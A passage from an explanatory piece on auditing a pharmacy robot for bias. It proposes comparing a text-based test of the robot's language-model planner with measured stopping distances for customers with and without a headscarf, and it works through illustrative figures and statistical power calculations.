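
By this rough calculation, only camera position clearly affected π0's success. The coefficients for colour, angle and distance are about as large as we would expect if those factors had no effect. An audit with people would need many more than five runs for each customer.

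### Giving one robot both tests

How well a text test predicts a robot's behaviour is an empirical question, and the pharmacy robot could help to answer it.

1. Save the prompts. For a week, engineers store every description that the robot's planner receives, so that the text test uses the words that occur in the shop.

2. Run the text test. Investigators change only the words about the customer's headscarf, convert the planner's choices into centimetres by the controller's own rule, and publish the predicted gap before the robot meets a tester.

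3. Run the audit. Testers visit with and without a headscarf while ceiling cameras measure the stopping distance. On a randomly chosen half of the visits, software deletes any mention of the headscarf before the description reaches the planner.

4. Compare the gaps with and without the deletion.

The average stopping distances might be:

| | Description unchanged | Headscarf deleted from the description |
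|---|---|---|
| Headscarf | 108 cm | 103 cm |
| No headscarf | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| Gap | 8 cm | 3 cm |

Here, 5 cm of the gap depends on the words that reach the planner. The other 3 cm comes from elsewhere, such as the detector. A text test that correctly predicted the planner's 5 cm would still miss more than a third of the gap the customer experiences. If the words' contribution varies between testers with a standard deviation of 6 cm, 14 testers give about an 80% chance of detecting an average contribution of 5 cm.

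Testing one robot with one cue gives only one comparison between prediction and measurement. Testing eight removable cues, such as a headscarf, a skullcap, a walking stick and a builder's jacket, on robots with three different planners would give 24. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.55 if the comparisons are roughly independent.

Noise in the audits lowers the correlation, however good the text test is. If the true gaps vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of 6 cm, and each audit measures its gap with a standard error of 6 cm, even a perfect prediction would correlate with the measurements at only:

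√[6² / (6² + 6²)] = 0.71

With a standard error of 2 cm, the limit rises to 0.95. A weak correlation from small audits could therefore result from imprecise audit measurements rather than a flaw in the text test.
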